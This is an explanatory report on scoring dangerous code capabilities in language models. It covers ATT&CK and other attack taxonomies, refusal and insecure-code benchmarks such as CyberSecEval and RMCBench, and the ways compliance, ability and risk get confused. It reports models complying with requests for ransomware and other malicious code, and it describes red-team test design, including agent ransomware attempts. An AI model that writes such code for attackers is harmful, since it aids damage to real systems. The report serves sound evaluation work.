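# Taxonomies for scoring dangerous code capabilities in frontier language models

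## Attack taxonomies and tests of code-writing models

Some of the code that people ask large language models to write would damage a working system. AI companies, government institutes and university groups therefore test how much a model could help an attacker. Many of them decide what to test and how to report it using an attack taxonomy, which is a shared list of categories for attacks, attacker actions, weaknesses or malicious programs. The best known is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, revises about twice a year. ATT&CK describes what attackers do to real computers, whereas many tests of language models only examine the code a model writes, without running it.

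In a simple case, an evaluator asks a model for a program that encrypts all the documents on a computer and leaves a note demanding payment. The model writes the program, and the evaluator saves it, but nobody ever runs it. The evaluator then has to fill two cells in the results table, one for the kind of attack and one for the score.

The obvious ATT&CK candidate for the first cell is MITRE's *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2019), which covers attackers who encrypt data on the machines they are attacking to cut the owners off from it. But the saved file has no target and hasn't cut anyone off from their data. Encryption alone doesn't show that a program is malicious, either. The entry's examples include the hacking group APT41 and the malicious program ShrinkLocker, both of which locked victims' machines with BitLocker, the disk encryption that Microsoft ships with Windows. Code that encrypts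 files is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and malicious uses. In this case, the ransom note is the main thing that distinguishes the program from a tool for protecting private files.

The second cell is harder to fill in. The model could earn credit for agreeing to the request, for writing code that looks right to a programmer, or for writing code that would work. A "1" is not very informative unless the evaluator says which of these it means.

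### How ATT&CK sorts what attackers do

MITRE started ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacker behaviour, in 2013 for an internal research project called FMX. One team imitated known attackers inside a closely monitored part of MITRE's corporate network while another tried to detect them, and both teams needed the same names for what the attackers did. The first public version, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the design document, explains the levels at which the catalogue describes behaviour. The table shows the document's example, the theft of login credentials from a Windows machine, at each level.

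| Level | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's immediate goal | Credential Access: get hold of passwords and other login secrets |
| Technique | A way of reaching that goal | OS Credential Dumping: copy the secrets out of the operating system |
| Sub-technique | A more specific form of the technique | LSASS Memory: take them from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins |
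| Procedure | The particular way in which an attacker or a program did it | The hacking group APT28 uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to get inside that process and read its memory |

The tactic is the "why" of an action and the technique is the "how". Some techniques, such as Data Encrypted for Impact, have no sub-techniques. Its entry lists many procedures directly under the technique, with one line for each group, program or campaign and a reference to the report that described it.

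MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that sub-techniques classify behaviour, while procedures describe use "in the wild" and can include several behaviours. The APT28 example involves PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory, each of which has its own entry. A tester who wants exactly one label per piece of code will soon have trouble, because a realistic malicious program does several things.

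The label also depends on the attacker's purpose. Strom and colleagues give the example of an attacker who deletes files. If the aim is to remove traces, the action belongs to File Deletion, which their version places under the tactic Defense Evasion (since split in two, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April). If the aim is to deprive the owner of the data, it belongs to Data Destruction, under Impact. The attacker could use the same commands for either purpose. An analyst investigating an attack can usually work out the aim from other activity on the machine, but someone scoring a test has only the wording of the request and any hints in the code.

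Entries rest on observed attacks. The curators work mainly from public reports of incidents, and they add malware samples, conference talks, blogs and open-source code. Strom and colleagues argue that this keeps the catalogue tied to threats that defenders are likely to meet, and keeps out attacks that are possible on paper but too awkward to be worth anyone's while. The rule has exceptions, which Strom and colleagues spell out by grading the evidence:

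- public sources report that attackers have used the behaviour;
- only non-public sources report its use, though public sources show that the technique exists;
- attackers are probably using it, but reports are scarce, for instance because the sources are sensitive;
- no source of any kind reports its use, but security researchers have published the method and attackers seem likely to take it up.

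The last grade is a real departure from "observed". MITRE's reason for allowing it is that attackers tend to adopt newly published methods quickly.

Strom and colleagues warn analysts not to assume that an attacker used a technique unless its use is reported or nothing else could explain what happened. By that standard, nobody has used Data Encrypted for Impact here, because the encryption program has not been run. However, ATT&CK also has entries for software, which it divides into malware and tools, and it lists the techniques that each program implements. Several of these listings describe what a program can do. The Conti ransomware, for example, is listed as able to encrypt files rapidly while skipping certain types. But the programs in ATT&CK generally have a history of use by attackers, and a program that a model has just written has none. The most defensible label for it is therefore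 conditional, naming the technique that the program would carry out if someone used it as the request describes.

Version 20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Smaller companion catalogues cover mobile devices and industrial control systems. A test with one item for each Enterprise technique and sub-technique would need 706 items, and more if it also covered the many procedures attackers can use for each one.

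### Other catalogues that evaluators use

ATT&CK and several related taxonomies classify different things, but reports on language models sometimes mention two or three of them as though they were interchangeable.

- The kill chain divides an intrusion into stages. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, written at the defence company Lockheed Martin, name seven: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender who blocks one of them stops the intrusion. ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include them all.
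- CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) lists attack patterns, the recurring ways of exploiting known weaknesses in applications. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* gives SQL injection as an example, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, and recommends CAPEC for application security and ATT&CK for network defence.
- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the kinds of mistake in code that make such attacks possible, such as a failure to check what a user typed into the form.
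- CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) gives a vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10.
- The Malware Behavior Catalog lists what malicious programs do, in terms meant for analysts who take samples apart.
- ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, mention prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that a model reads, against a company's chatbot.

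The encryption program shows how little these taxonomies overlap. It belongs to the last stage of the kill chain, actions on objectives. The Malware Behavior Catalog fits it fairly well because the catalog covers programs rather than whole intrusions. CAPEC and CWE are of little use because the program as requested exploits no flaw. CVSS does not rate the program either; it would score only the vulnerability, if any, that an attacker used to bring the program in. ATLAS does not apply because the model in this test wrote the program and was not its target.

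The catalogues also differ in how finely they divide attacks. Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between the kill chain and databases of exploits and malware. They consider the kill chain too coarse to show which individual actions an attacker took and how one led to another, and the databases detailed but little help in understanding when or why anyone would use an item. Test designers face the same trade-off, since seven stages would put programs with almost nothing in common under one label, while with a category for each known exploit, hardly any category would hold more than one test item.

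### How a test runs

In the simplest version, the evaluator prepares a set of requests and assigns each to a category. The evaluator then gives the model one request at a time under fixed settings, often repeating each one because the model's answers can vary. A grader reviews the stored answers.

The grader may be a person, a program or a judge model, which is a language model that labels or grades another model's requests or answers. A security specialist can read the encryption program and notice that it never stores the key, so the attacker could not restore the files even after payment, but this kind of review is slow and expensive. An automatic check is fast and repeatable, but it covers only what its author thought of, such as whether the code compiles or calls an encryption library. Examining code in this way without running it is called static analysis. A judge model can grade thousands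 of answers against written criteria at low cost, but it also judges only the text, so it can approve code that reads well but fails as soon as it tries to access a disk.

Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based tests from task-based ones in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*. In knowledge-based tests, the model writes no code and instead answers questions, often multiple-choice, about security standards, tools and attack methods. These tests are easy to mark and repeat, but a model may have seen a public question set during training and be reciting the answers.

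In a task-based test, the model works as an agent. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. It passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. The computer is a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run under observation, or a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks. A program can grade the test by checking the state of the machine at the end, for instance whether the agent has found a secret string that the designers hid there.

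Agent tests have their own problems. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles that are deliberately made vulnerable and come with hints. Real networks are less vulnerable and offer fewer hints. Other tests confine the agent to one machine. Missotten and colleagues object that this leaves out lateral movement, the spread from one computer to the next, which they regard as central to what attackers do once inside. They also point out that the model and the environment both behave partly at random, so runs of the same test can end very differently. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do the next time.

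### Five objects that can earn a score

Any of these tests can score one or more of five objects.

1. The request is what the evaluator asked for. It can carry a category and a rating for harmfulness or difficulty. These describe the test, and they would be the same for any model.
2. The answer is everything the model returned, including explanations, warnings and refusals. Its simplest score is whether the model complied, and averaging over many harmful requests gives a compliance rate, the share that the model answers rather than refuses.
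3. The artefact is the piece of code or the file that the model produced, considered apart from whether anyone runs it. A reader or a static-analysis program can judge whether it is complete and whether it seems to do what the request described.
4. A run of the artefact is what happens when someone executes it under stated conditions. For the encryption program this could mean a sandbox full of dummy documents, and the observation would be whether they are unreadable afterwards.
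5. A whole operation is a sequence of actions against a system or a network in pursuit of a goal, with all the obstacles between the first action and the last.

The difference between the fourth object and the fifth is easy to underestimate. According to MITRE's entry on encryption, attackers may have to change file permissions or restart machines before they can get at the files, and ransomware designed to do the most damage may have worm-like features and spread through stolen accounts. A program that encrypts dummy documents in a sandbox has done none of this. It also starts with a foothold on the machine and permission to run, which an intruder has to work to get.

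Labels, like scores, apply to particular objects, so a request and the code produced in response may need different labels. Suppose the model had answered the request for ransomware with a short demonstration that encrypts one sample file and then decrypts it. The request would still belong to Data Encrypted for Impact, but the code would not, and an evaluator who copied the request's label onto the code would wrongly report that the model had produced ransomware.

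The evaluator in the opening case has material for the first three objects, because the request has a category, the answer complied, and someone can read and judge the artefact. There was no run and no operation, so the evaluator should leave those cells blank. A zero would mean that someone tried the program and it failed. Readers need to see this difference, but many results tables that print a single percentage for each category hide it.

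### Why evaluators want shared categories

An existing taxonomy is useful mainly because it helps a team choose test items, even though inventing its own categories would avoid much of this trouble. Evaluators working without one tend to write requests for the attacks they already know, which are usually the famous ones. A catalogue that other people compiled from incident reports prompts them to consider other attacks, and the procedures under each entry show what a realistic request would involve.

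The same list also shows what tests leave out. Missotten and colleagues mapped six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for automated penetration testing, the authorised probing of a network's defences, onto the Enterprise part of ATT&CK. The benchmarks covered its categories only partially and unevenly, and the researchers single out the tactics that follow the initial break-in as an area to expand. In support, they cite a 2016 industry study which reported that attackers spend about 80 per cent of their operational time on lateral movement. The figure is old and I would not rely on its exact value, but a benchmark without lateral movement leaves out a large part of the work.

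Shared categories also make models easier to compare. If two laboratories report results for Credential Access, a reader can compare them, and a developer can see whether a new model has improved in that category or in another. The laboratories' results are comparable only if they scored the same thing with similar test items. If one asked multiple-choice questions about stolen passwords and the other observed an agent stealing passwords, the shared category name would hide the difference.

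Security teams, who have to act on the results, already organise their work by ATT&CK technique. They record which techniques their monitoring can detect, and they rehearse attacks one technique at a time. MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey by an independent analyst in which more than 80 per cent of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy. MITRE has an interest in reporting a high number, but few people in the field would dispute that ATT&CK's vocabulary is widely used. A security team can use a finding that a model writes working code for a named technique to decide which of its detections to check first.

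AI companies also use ATT&CK to describe real incidents. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped AI-assisted attacks onto ATT&CK for the developer Anthropic, and shared some of the results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. Their findings cast doubt on the habit of judging how dangerous an attacker is by technical sophistication or the number of different techniques used. This matters to evaluators because a count of techniques is the easiest score to draw from a taxonomy.

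Strom and colleagues had already warned defenders against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. Their example is ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Attackers run it to learn about the network they are on, so it falls under the technique System Network Configuration Discovery, but administrators also run it constantly to fix connections. Detecting that one command does not cover the technique, because an attacker can get the same details through PowerShell. They therefore expect anyone who claims to cover a technique to be able to explain which procedures they cover. It is fair to expect the same of claims about a language model. A model that can produce the ipconfig command has succeeded at one procedure of one technique, using information available in a beginner's guide to Windows.

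## Willingness, knowledge, ability and risk

Some capabilities, such as producing the ipconfig command, are hardly dangerous. When evaluators report a "dangerous capability", their score may measure the model's willingness, its knowledge, its ability, or the risk it poses.

- Willingness is how readily a model answers harmful requests. Evaluators usually report it as a compliance rate.
- Knowledge is how much the model can correctly state about attacks, for instance in a multiple-choice test.
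- Ability is how reliably the model produces code that works.
- Risk is the harm to expect in the world from people's use of the model. It depends on how often they attack with its help and how much damage each attack does.

Strictly, a capability is what a model can do under stated conditions when it tries. Knowledge and ability are capabilities in this sense, but willingness and risk are not. A model can score high on any one of the four and low on another, as these hypothetical models do.

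| High | Low | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Knowledge | A small model without safety training answers every question about attacks and gets most of them wrong |
| Willingness | Ability | A model agrees to every request for ransomware and returns programs that crash on opening the first file |
| Willingness | Risk | A model writes any malicious program on request, but only ones that attackers can already download free of charge |
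| Knowledge | Ability | A model passes an exam on password theft but cannot write a program that steals one |
| Knowledge | Risk | A model can explain every technique in ATT&CK but runs only on an isolated computer in a laboratory |
| Risk | Ability | A model writes nothing beyond simple scripts, but saves thousands of criminals the wages of a programmer |

Willingness and ability are especially easy to mix up, because a model shows its ability only on requests it answers. If the model refuses to write the encryption program from the opening case, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have written one, and should leave the ability score blank.

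Willingness also comes in degrees. A model that supplied the encryption routine for ransomware but left out the ransom note, for example, would have complied only in part. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, models complied fully with 17 per cent of harmful requests and partly with another 4 per cent. A safety filter blocked a further 2 per cent, so the model never replied. Compliance, full or partial, ranged from 8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B to 38 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Evaluators have to decide how to count partial answers and blocked requests, and the choice can matter a good deal.

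### Two tests called "code security"

A developer who reports that a model does well on "code security" may mean that it refuses to write malicious code, or that its ordinary code contains few exploitable bugs. Young and Moody (2026) complain in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of thirteen collections of malicious requests, that researchers routinely confuse the two. Refusal tests cover deliberate misuse by sending requests for malicious software and recording whether the model declines. Vulnerability tests cover the risk that people get insecure software without asking for it. They send everyday programming requests and examine the resulting code for weaknesses, often using CWE labels.

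A recent vulnerability test shows that the second kind of score has little to do with attackers. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six coding agents. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether each program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. For example, an importer for compressed files might open ordinary archives correctly but let a specially made one write files outside the intended folder.

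Depending on the model, between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of the programs worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1 per cent of the tasks. The researchers deliberately favoured difficult cases, so these figures don't estimate how much everyday generated code is insecure. They also don't indicate how any of the six models would respond to a request for ransomware, since a model could refuse every malicious request and still write insecure code.

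*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive versions of models from each of seven families. In every family, the newest version wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first, but some working code still failed the security tests. The study did not examine malicious use, so its results don't show that newer models help attackers less.

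Refusal tests and security tests can both be passed trivially. A model that refuses everything passes every refusal test, and a program that does nothing passes every security test. Wu and colleagues point out the security problem and give credit only for code that also works. Refusals can also lower a model's security score, because Wu and colleagues count missing attempts as failures, and a model that refused one of their ordinary programming tasks would lose credit for secure programming.

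A benchmark's name doesn't always show which test someone ran. Santos de Moura and colleagues discuss CyberSecEval, a suite of security tests for language models, as a test for insecure code, while Young and Moody's review lists it among collections of malicious requests. Both descriptions are right because the suite contains both kinds of test. *PurpCode* (2025), a study on training models to write safer code, avoids this confusion by reporting secure code and malicious assistance under separate headings.

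### Separating requests for code from requests for knowledge

Refusal tests often mix requests for a program, such as one that records keystrokes, with questions about how such programs work. A model that refuses to write the programs but answers the questions can have the same overall refusal rate as a model that does the reverse, even though the second model provides working tools.

Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, set out to separate requests for code from requests for knowledge. They took 3,133 requests from four public benchmarks, which were RMCBench, MalwareBench, CySecBench and harmful_behaviors, a general collection of harmful requests. Five judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, each labelled every request either CODE, if it called for software that could run, or KNOWLEDGE, if it called for information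 in ordinary language. Each request received the label chosen by at least three of the five judges.

The judges assigned 1,618 requests to CODE and 1,515 to KNOWLEDGE. After a final check on length and record quality, Young and Moody kept 1,554 code requests as the main bank and 388 knowledge requests as a comparison set.

They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.876 for the judges. Kappa measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

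κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement, the share of pairs of judges who gave a request the same label, averaged over all requests. Five judges make ten pairs, so a request scores 1 if the vote is 5–0, 0.6 if it is 4–1 (six pairs agree) and 0.4 if it is 3–2 (four pairs agree). E is the agreement expected by chance: the square of the overall share of CODE votes plus the square of the overall share of KNOWLEDGE votes. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

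Two invented sets of four requests show how it behaves.

| Set | Votes, CODE–KNOWLEDGE | A | Share of CODE votes | E | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half code, half knowledge | 5–0, 4–1, 1–4, 0–5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All code | 5–0, 5–0, 4–1, 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

The judges agree equally often in both sets, but kappa is below zero in the set where nearly all votes are for CODE. When one label is that common, two judges would usually agree by chance, and kappa subtracts that expected agreement.

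This happened in the prompt bank. Young and Moody report a kappa of −0.001 for RMCBench, where all 473 requests ended up as CODE, and they rightly attribute it to the lack of variety in the labels. They report 1.000 for MalwareBench, but every judge labelled every request CODE, so A and E both equal 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is more informative for the other two sources because they contain both kinds of request. It was 0.942 for harmful_behaviors and 0.775 for CySecBench, which has more requests near the boundary.

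The overall 0.876 covers only the 2,488 requests that all five judges labeled. Of these, 2,170 were unanimous, 194 split 4–1 and 124 split 3–2, which gives an observed agreement of about 0.94. On the remaining 645 requests, at least one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer.

The paper says that the winning label received at least three votes for every request, yet its breakdown includes requests where two judges failed and the winning label had only two votes. Young and Moody (2026) describe a larger successor bank in *Code as a Weapon* and count 98 requests from the first bank as ambiguous. These make up about 3 per cent of the first bank, too few to change the overall results, but anyone who reuses the bank should check them.

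### Borderline requests and the limits of agreement

The label depends on the form of the expected output, whatever verb the request uses. A request to "create" an algorithm for spreading false information can therefore count as KNOWLEDGE, if the judges expect an abstract procedure and not a program. This works well enough for requests that clearly want a program or clearly want an explanation. Other requests are harder:

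- One request in the successor bank asks for a method of hiding what an application really does. The judges split 3–2 in favour of KNOWLEDGE, but a model could reasonably answer with an explanation or with a working tool.
- Someone asks how ransomware chooses which files to encrypt and wants a short example in Python. The request asks for both kinds of output, and the judge has to ignore one of them.
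- Someone asks for step-by-step instructions for displaying a computer's network settings. The answer is ordinary text, but one of the steps is a command that runs as soon as the reader types it.

Young and Moody tried four labels, including MIXED and UNCLEAR. The judges agreed less, mostly because they disagreed about what counted as MIXED, and the researchers went back to two labels. Two labels are easier to use, but kappa is high partly because the judges could not choose a label they would have disagreed about.

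Agreement among models also doesn't prove that they are right. The five judges may share biases from similar training data, and all of them use the same instructions and eight worked examples. Young and Moody acknowledge that they did not compare the labels with human labels. Having security specialists label a sample of a few hundred requests would be a better check than adding a sixth model.

*Code as a Weapon* presents a different check. A new panel of judges relabelled the original 3,133 requests, and its majority labels matched the old ones on 94.45 per cent of them. The paper presents this as evidence that the distinction is real and does not depend on the choice of judges. It also describes the panels as having no judge in common, but Qwen3-Coder-Next appears in both lists. The result suggests that replacing most of the judges makes little difference. Both panels used the same instructions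 word for word, so the result can't show that those instructions put the boundary in the right place.

Another limit is that the judges did not decide whether a request was malicious, which the word "malicious" in the title makes easy to miss. Under their instructions, a request for a pocket calculator would also be CODE. The 1,554 requests count as malicious because the original benchmarks collected them as such, and the kappa of 0.876 is not evidence that this classification is correct.

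Whether the distinction matters in practice depends on whether models treat requests for harmful knowledge and requests for harmful code differently. Young and Moody's review reports one result from a companion benchmark of thirteen coding models, which they describe as unpublished. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge, and the gap in refusal rates between the two kinds of request ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. The review describes the models as "complying" with requests for code at lower rates, but the context makes sense only if the word should be "refusing", meaning that the models were more willing to write harmful code than to explain harmful subjects.

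If that reading is correct, the result is a strong reason to report the two rates separately. But the gap in refusals might be due to the subject of the requests rather than the form of the output. The bank's 388 requests for knowledge all come from harmful_behaviors, which covers many kinds of harm, while most of the requests for code concern malware and hacking. Comparing the 388 with the 129 requests for code from the same collection would reduce this problem, and the bank's labels make that comparison possible.

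### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

Even a perfect measurement of a model's willingness, knowledge and ability would not determine how much risk it poses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue this in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, criticizing benchmark papers that treat a model's success at a task as direct evidence of danger.

1. Estimating a risk takes three steps: identifying a hazard, working out how often it will occur, and working out how bad the consequences will be.
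2. Evaluators identify a hazard when they choose a capability to test, such as writing ransomware.
3. The test result covers part of the frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that does the job reliably. The rest depends on whether the model makes attacks cheaper, lets attackers reach more victims at once, requires less skill or helps them get past defences.
4. The consequences depend on which attackers take up the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it enables more people to attack. A benchmark score contains none of this.
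5. A capability score by itself therefore cannot show how large the risk is.

The conclusion follows if factors outside the model make a real difference, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main evidence that they do is phishing. Studies had shown that models write effective phishing emails at low cost and in good English. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domains. They suggest that the difficulty of writing the emails had never limited phishing.

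This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the totals don't distinguish emails written by models from emails written by people. They would look the same whether attackers had ignored the models or used them to replace human writers. The authors also acknowledge that adoption may only have been slow. Still, the example shows that a model can be good at a task without any visible change in the number of attacks.

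They then applied their framework to chatbots that assist attackers. They wrote 100 requests for help with small technical steps, mostly dual-use ones. The text lists eight ATT&CK tactics: Reconnaissance, Execution, Persistence, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Collection, and Command and Control. The table adds a ninth, Privilege Escalation, with 16 requests. No requests covered Lateral Movement, the same gap that Missotten and colleagues found troubling in tests of penetration-testing agents.

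Each request came in two versions, one that stated the malicious purpose and a neutral one that asked only the technical question. The researchers measured compliance on both versions, and on requests from CyberSecEval 2 and HarmBench, a general test of harmful requests. They measured accuracy only on the neutral version, either by searching the answer for expected strings or by running the model's script in an isolated container. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

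| Model | Complied: HarmBench | Complied: CyberSecEval 2 | Complied: purpose stated | Complied: neutral | Correct: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 50 | 64 | 93 | 55 |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 45 | 68 | 99 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34 | 60 | 81 | 90 | 33 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times, so the scores don't describe current models. The differences between the columns are still useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 8 per cent of one set of requests and 93 per cent of another, so a compliance rate means little without a description of the requests. A high compliance rate also doesn't show that a model is able to do the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined only 10 per cent of the neutral requests, including those that a safety filter blocked, but it answered just 33 per cent correctly and gave wrong answers to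 at least 57 per cent.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that this kind of assistance posed only a moderate risk. It helped people with some technical knowledge work a little faster, but it didn't let beginners carry out whole attacks or let anyone attack on a much larger scale. This seems sensible for the time, but they reached it by reasoning about attackers and did not measure frequency or consequences. The "moderate" rating is therefore a considered opinion, unlike the accuracy, which they measured.

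Their recommendations would help fill this gap. They advise evaluators to compare the model with what attackers manage without AI and with the tools attackers already use, and to include costs. The first comparison measures uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. The ransomware author who could have downloaded an equally good program gets no uplift from a model that writes one, even if the code works well.

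Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves set out a reasonable defense of broad testing. Nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will take up, and a change in technology or circumstances can quickly make an impractical attack practical. Broad testing gives early warning because capability limits what risk is possible. For example, a model that can't write working ransomware can't add to the risk by writing it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their own framework is incomplete, but answer that researchers have limited time and need some way to choose what to test.

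The two positions are compatible as long as the evaluator claims only a limit. Even then, the test must bring out what the model can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that an agent may fail with one scaffold but succeed with a better one that an attacker has built. A refusal does not establish a limit on ability, because the model has not attempted the task.

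## Sorting requests by attack technique and by type of malware

To test models broadly, people who collect harmful coding requests have mostly sorted them in one of two ways. Some sort by what the attacker does, using ATT&CK's tactics or techniques as categories. Others sort by the kind of program that results, such as ransomware or spyware, which secretly watches the user. The choice also affects the content of the requests, since those written for a technique tend to cover one step of an attack, whereas those written for a type of malware usually cover a whole program.

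### How CyberSecEval turned ATT&CK into requests

Meta released CyberSecEval in December 2023. It tests for insecure code and also measures how readily a model helps with attacks. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) recognise that code can be dual-use, like the encryption program in the opening case, so they state the malicious purpose in the request and examine the model's response.

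1. Security engineers who specialise in attacks wrote sentence fragments of three kinds: who is asking, what form the help should take, and which attacker behaviour it concerns.
2. The team combined the fragments in every possible way to make complete requests.
3. Llama-70b-chat, one of Meta's own models, rewrote these to make them more varied and complex. The result was 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories.
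4. Each model under test answered every request three times.
5. A pattern matcher searched the answers for refusals.
6. If it found none, Llama-70b-chat expanded on what the answer would mean for an attack. A second model, CodeLlama-13b, then read the answer and the expansion and judged whether the answer was truly malicious.
7. The score was the number of answers judged malicious, divided by the number of all answers.

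The ten categories are Reconnaissance, Discovery, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Persistence, Evasion, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration. These are all tactics, so the labels don't identify the technique. The set omits Credential Access and Impact, although Bhatt and colleagues describe it as covering all ATT&CK categories. Impact includes the technique Data Encrypted for Impact, so the central function of ransomware has no category.

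Some labels are also doubtful. The team inspected the rewritten requests and found that they drew more varied answers, but does not report checking that each request still fitted its category. One published sample fragment, about crawling websites for information on an organisation, is labelled Execution, although the paper defines Execution as getting the attacker's code to run on a machine and Reconnaissance as gathering information about a target.

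### What the 53 per cent measured

Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average, the models complied with 53 per cent of the requests according to the paper's summary and conclusion, or 52 per cent according to its results section. The researchers counted an answer as helpful if it was directly related to the request and contributed significantly to fulfilling it. Both code and advice could qualify, so the figure doesn't separate what Young and Moody later labelled CODE and KNOWLEDGE.

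The remaining 47 per cent includes useless attempts to help as well as refusals, so it isn't a refusal rate either. The score therefore mixes willingness with ability, which matters for one of the main findings, that the Code Llama models complied more often than the Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that Code Llama was better at programming and may also have had less safety training, but their score can't be used to separate the two effects.

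They did check the judging. People inspected 465 randomly chosen answers and found that 94 per cent of those the pipeline flagged as helpful really were (its precision), and that it caught 84 per cent of all the helpful ones (its recall). These two figures allow a rough correction of the average:

share of helpful answers = share flagged × precision / recall = 0.53 × 0.94 / 0.84 ≈ 0.59

If the sample was typical, the judges missed more helpful answers than they wrongly flagged, and the true average was closer to 59 per cent. The correction relies on the inspectors' idea of helpfulness, which the paper calls subjective. It doesn't show whether the code worked, because the test didn't include running it.

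Compliance also depended on the category. The models resisted requests about Evasion and Execution most, and were more helpful with Discovery and Reconnaissance, where a request to map a network could come from its administrator. (One of the paper's summary points reverses this result and describes the models as more cautious with dual-use requests.) Every category has 100 requests, so network scanning counts as much toward the average as hiding from security software, and a different mix of requests would have changed the average for the same models.

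The 53 per cent figure is also a questionable measure of misconduct. Bhatt and colleagues say that they test openly malicious requests, yet several of their sample fragments present the asker as a security professional, and some ask for a harmless demonstration. A developer could reasonably want a model to answer some of these. The team also acknowledges that the requests were all in English, that each conversation lasted one turn, and that nobody tested whether separate answers would fit together into a complete attack.

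The safest conclusion is that in late 2023 these models often gave answers that looked useful to an attacker, and their safety training did not reliably prevent this. The test didn't show that the models could supply half of the programs an attacker needs.

### Later versions of CyberSecEval

Meta added to the suite in two papers in 2024, which Young and Moody summarise in their review. The second version introduced tests of prompt injection, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and code interpreters, the tools a model uses to run code it has written. It also introduced a false refusal rate, which measures how often a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous. The rate identifies models that score well only by refusing everything.

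The third version of CyberSecEval moved further from judging text. It covered eight kinds of risk, including automated social engineering, help for human attackers, and attacks that an agent carries out by itself. In the test of autonomous attacks, an agent attempted a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows virtual machine. Because the suite now covers both chatbots' answers and agents' actions, an evaluator who reports "a CyberSecEval score" should name the version and the test.

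In May 2026 Young and Moody still called it the longest-running suite of cybersecurity tests for language models. Researchers continue to use it for comparison, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda did with the second version. But the original thousand requests have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained newer models on them, and a low compliance rate could partly reflect familiarity with the test. The category Evasion also no longer matches a single ATT&CK tactic, because MITRE has split Defense Evasion.

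### Three collections with other categories

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a plain list of malware types. The researchers searched GitHub for popular repositories described as malware or malicious code, found 392, and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what the code did. Two of them corrected the summaries, removed duplicates and wrote requests based on them. Other requests supply existing code and ask the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. The set contains 473 requests in all.

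Chen and colleagues sorted them into eleven types: viruses, worms, Trojan horses, spyware, adware, ransomware, rootkits, phishing, vulnerability exploitation, network attacks and others. Ten come from Microsoft's classification of malware, and the researchers added network attacks because these were common in the code they had collected. Even this list mixes several criteria. "Worm" describes how a program spreads, "rootkit" that it hides, and "ransomware" how its owner makes money, while phishing is a way of deceiving people and may not involve malware.

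The models refused phishing requests least often, at 14 per cent, and vulnerability exploitation requests most often. The subject alone may not explain this difference. On average, the models refused 40 per cent of requests written in words but only 12 per cent of those that supplied code, and the breakdown by type doesn't separate the two. A type with many code-based requests would have a low refusal rate whatever its subject.

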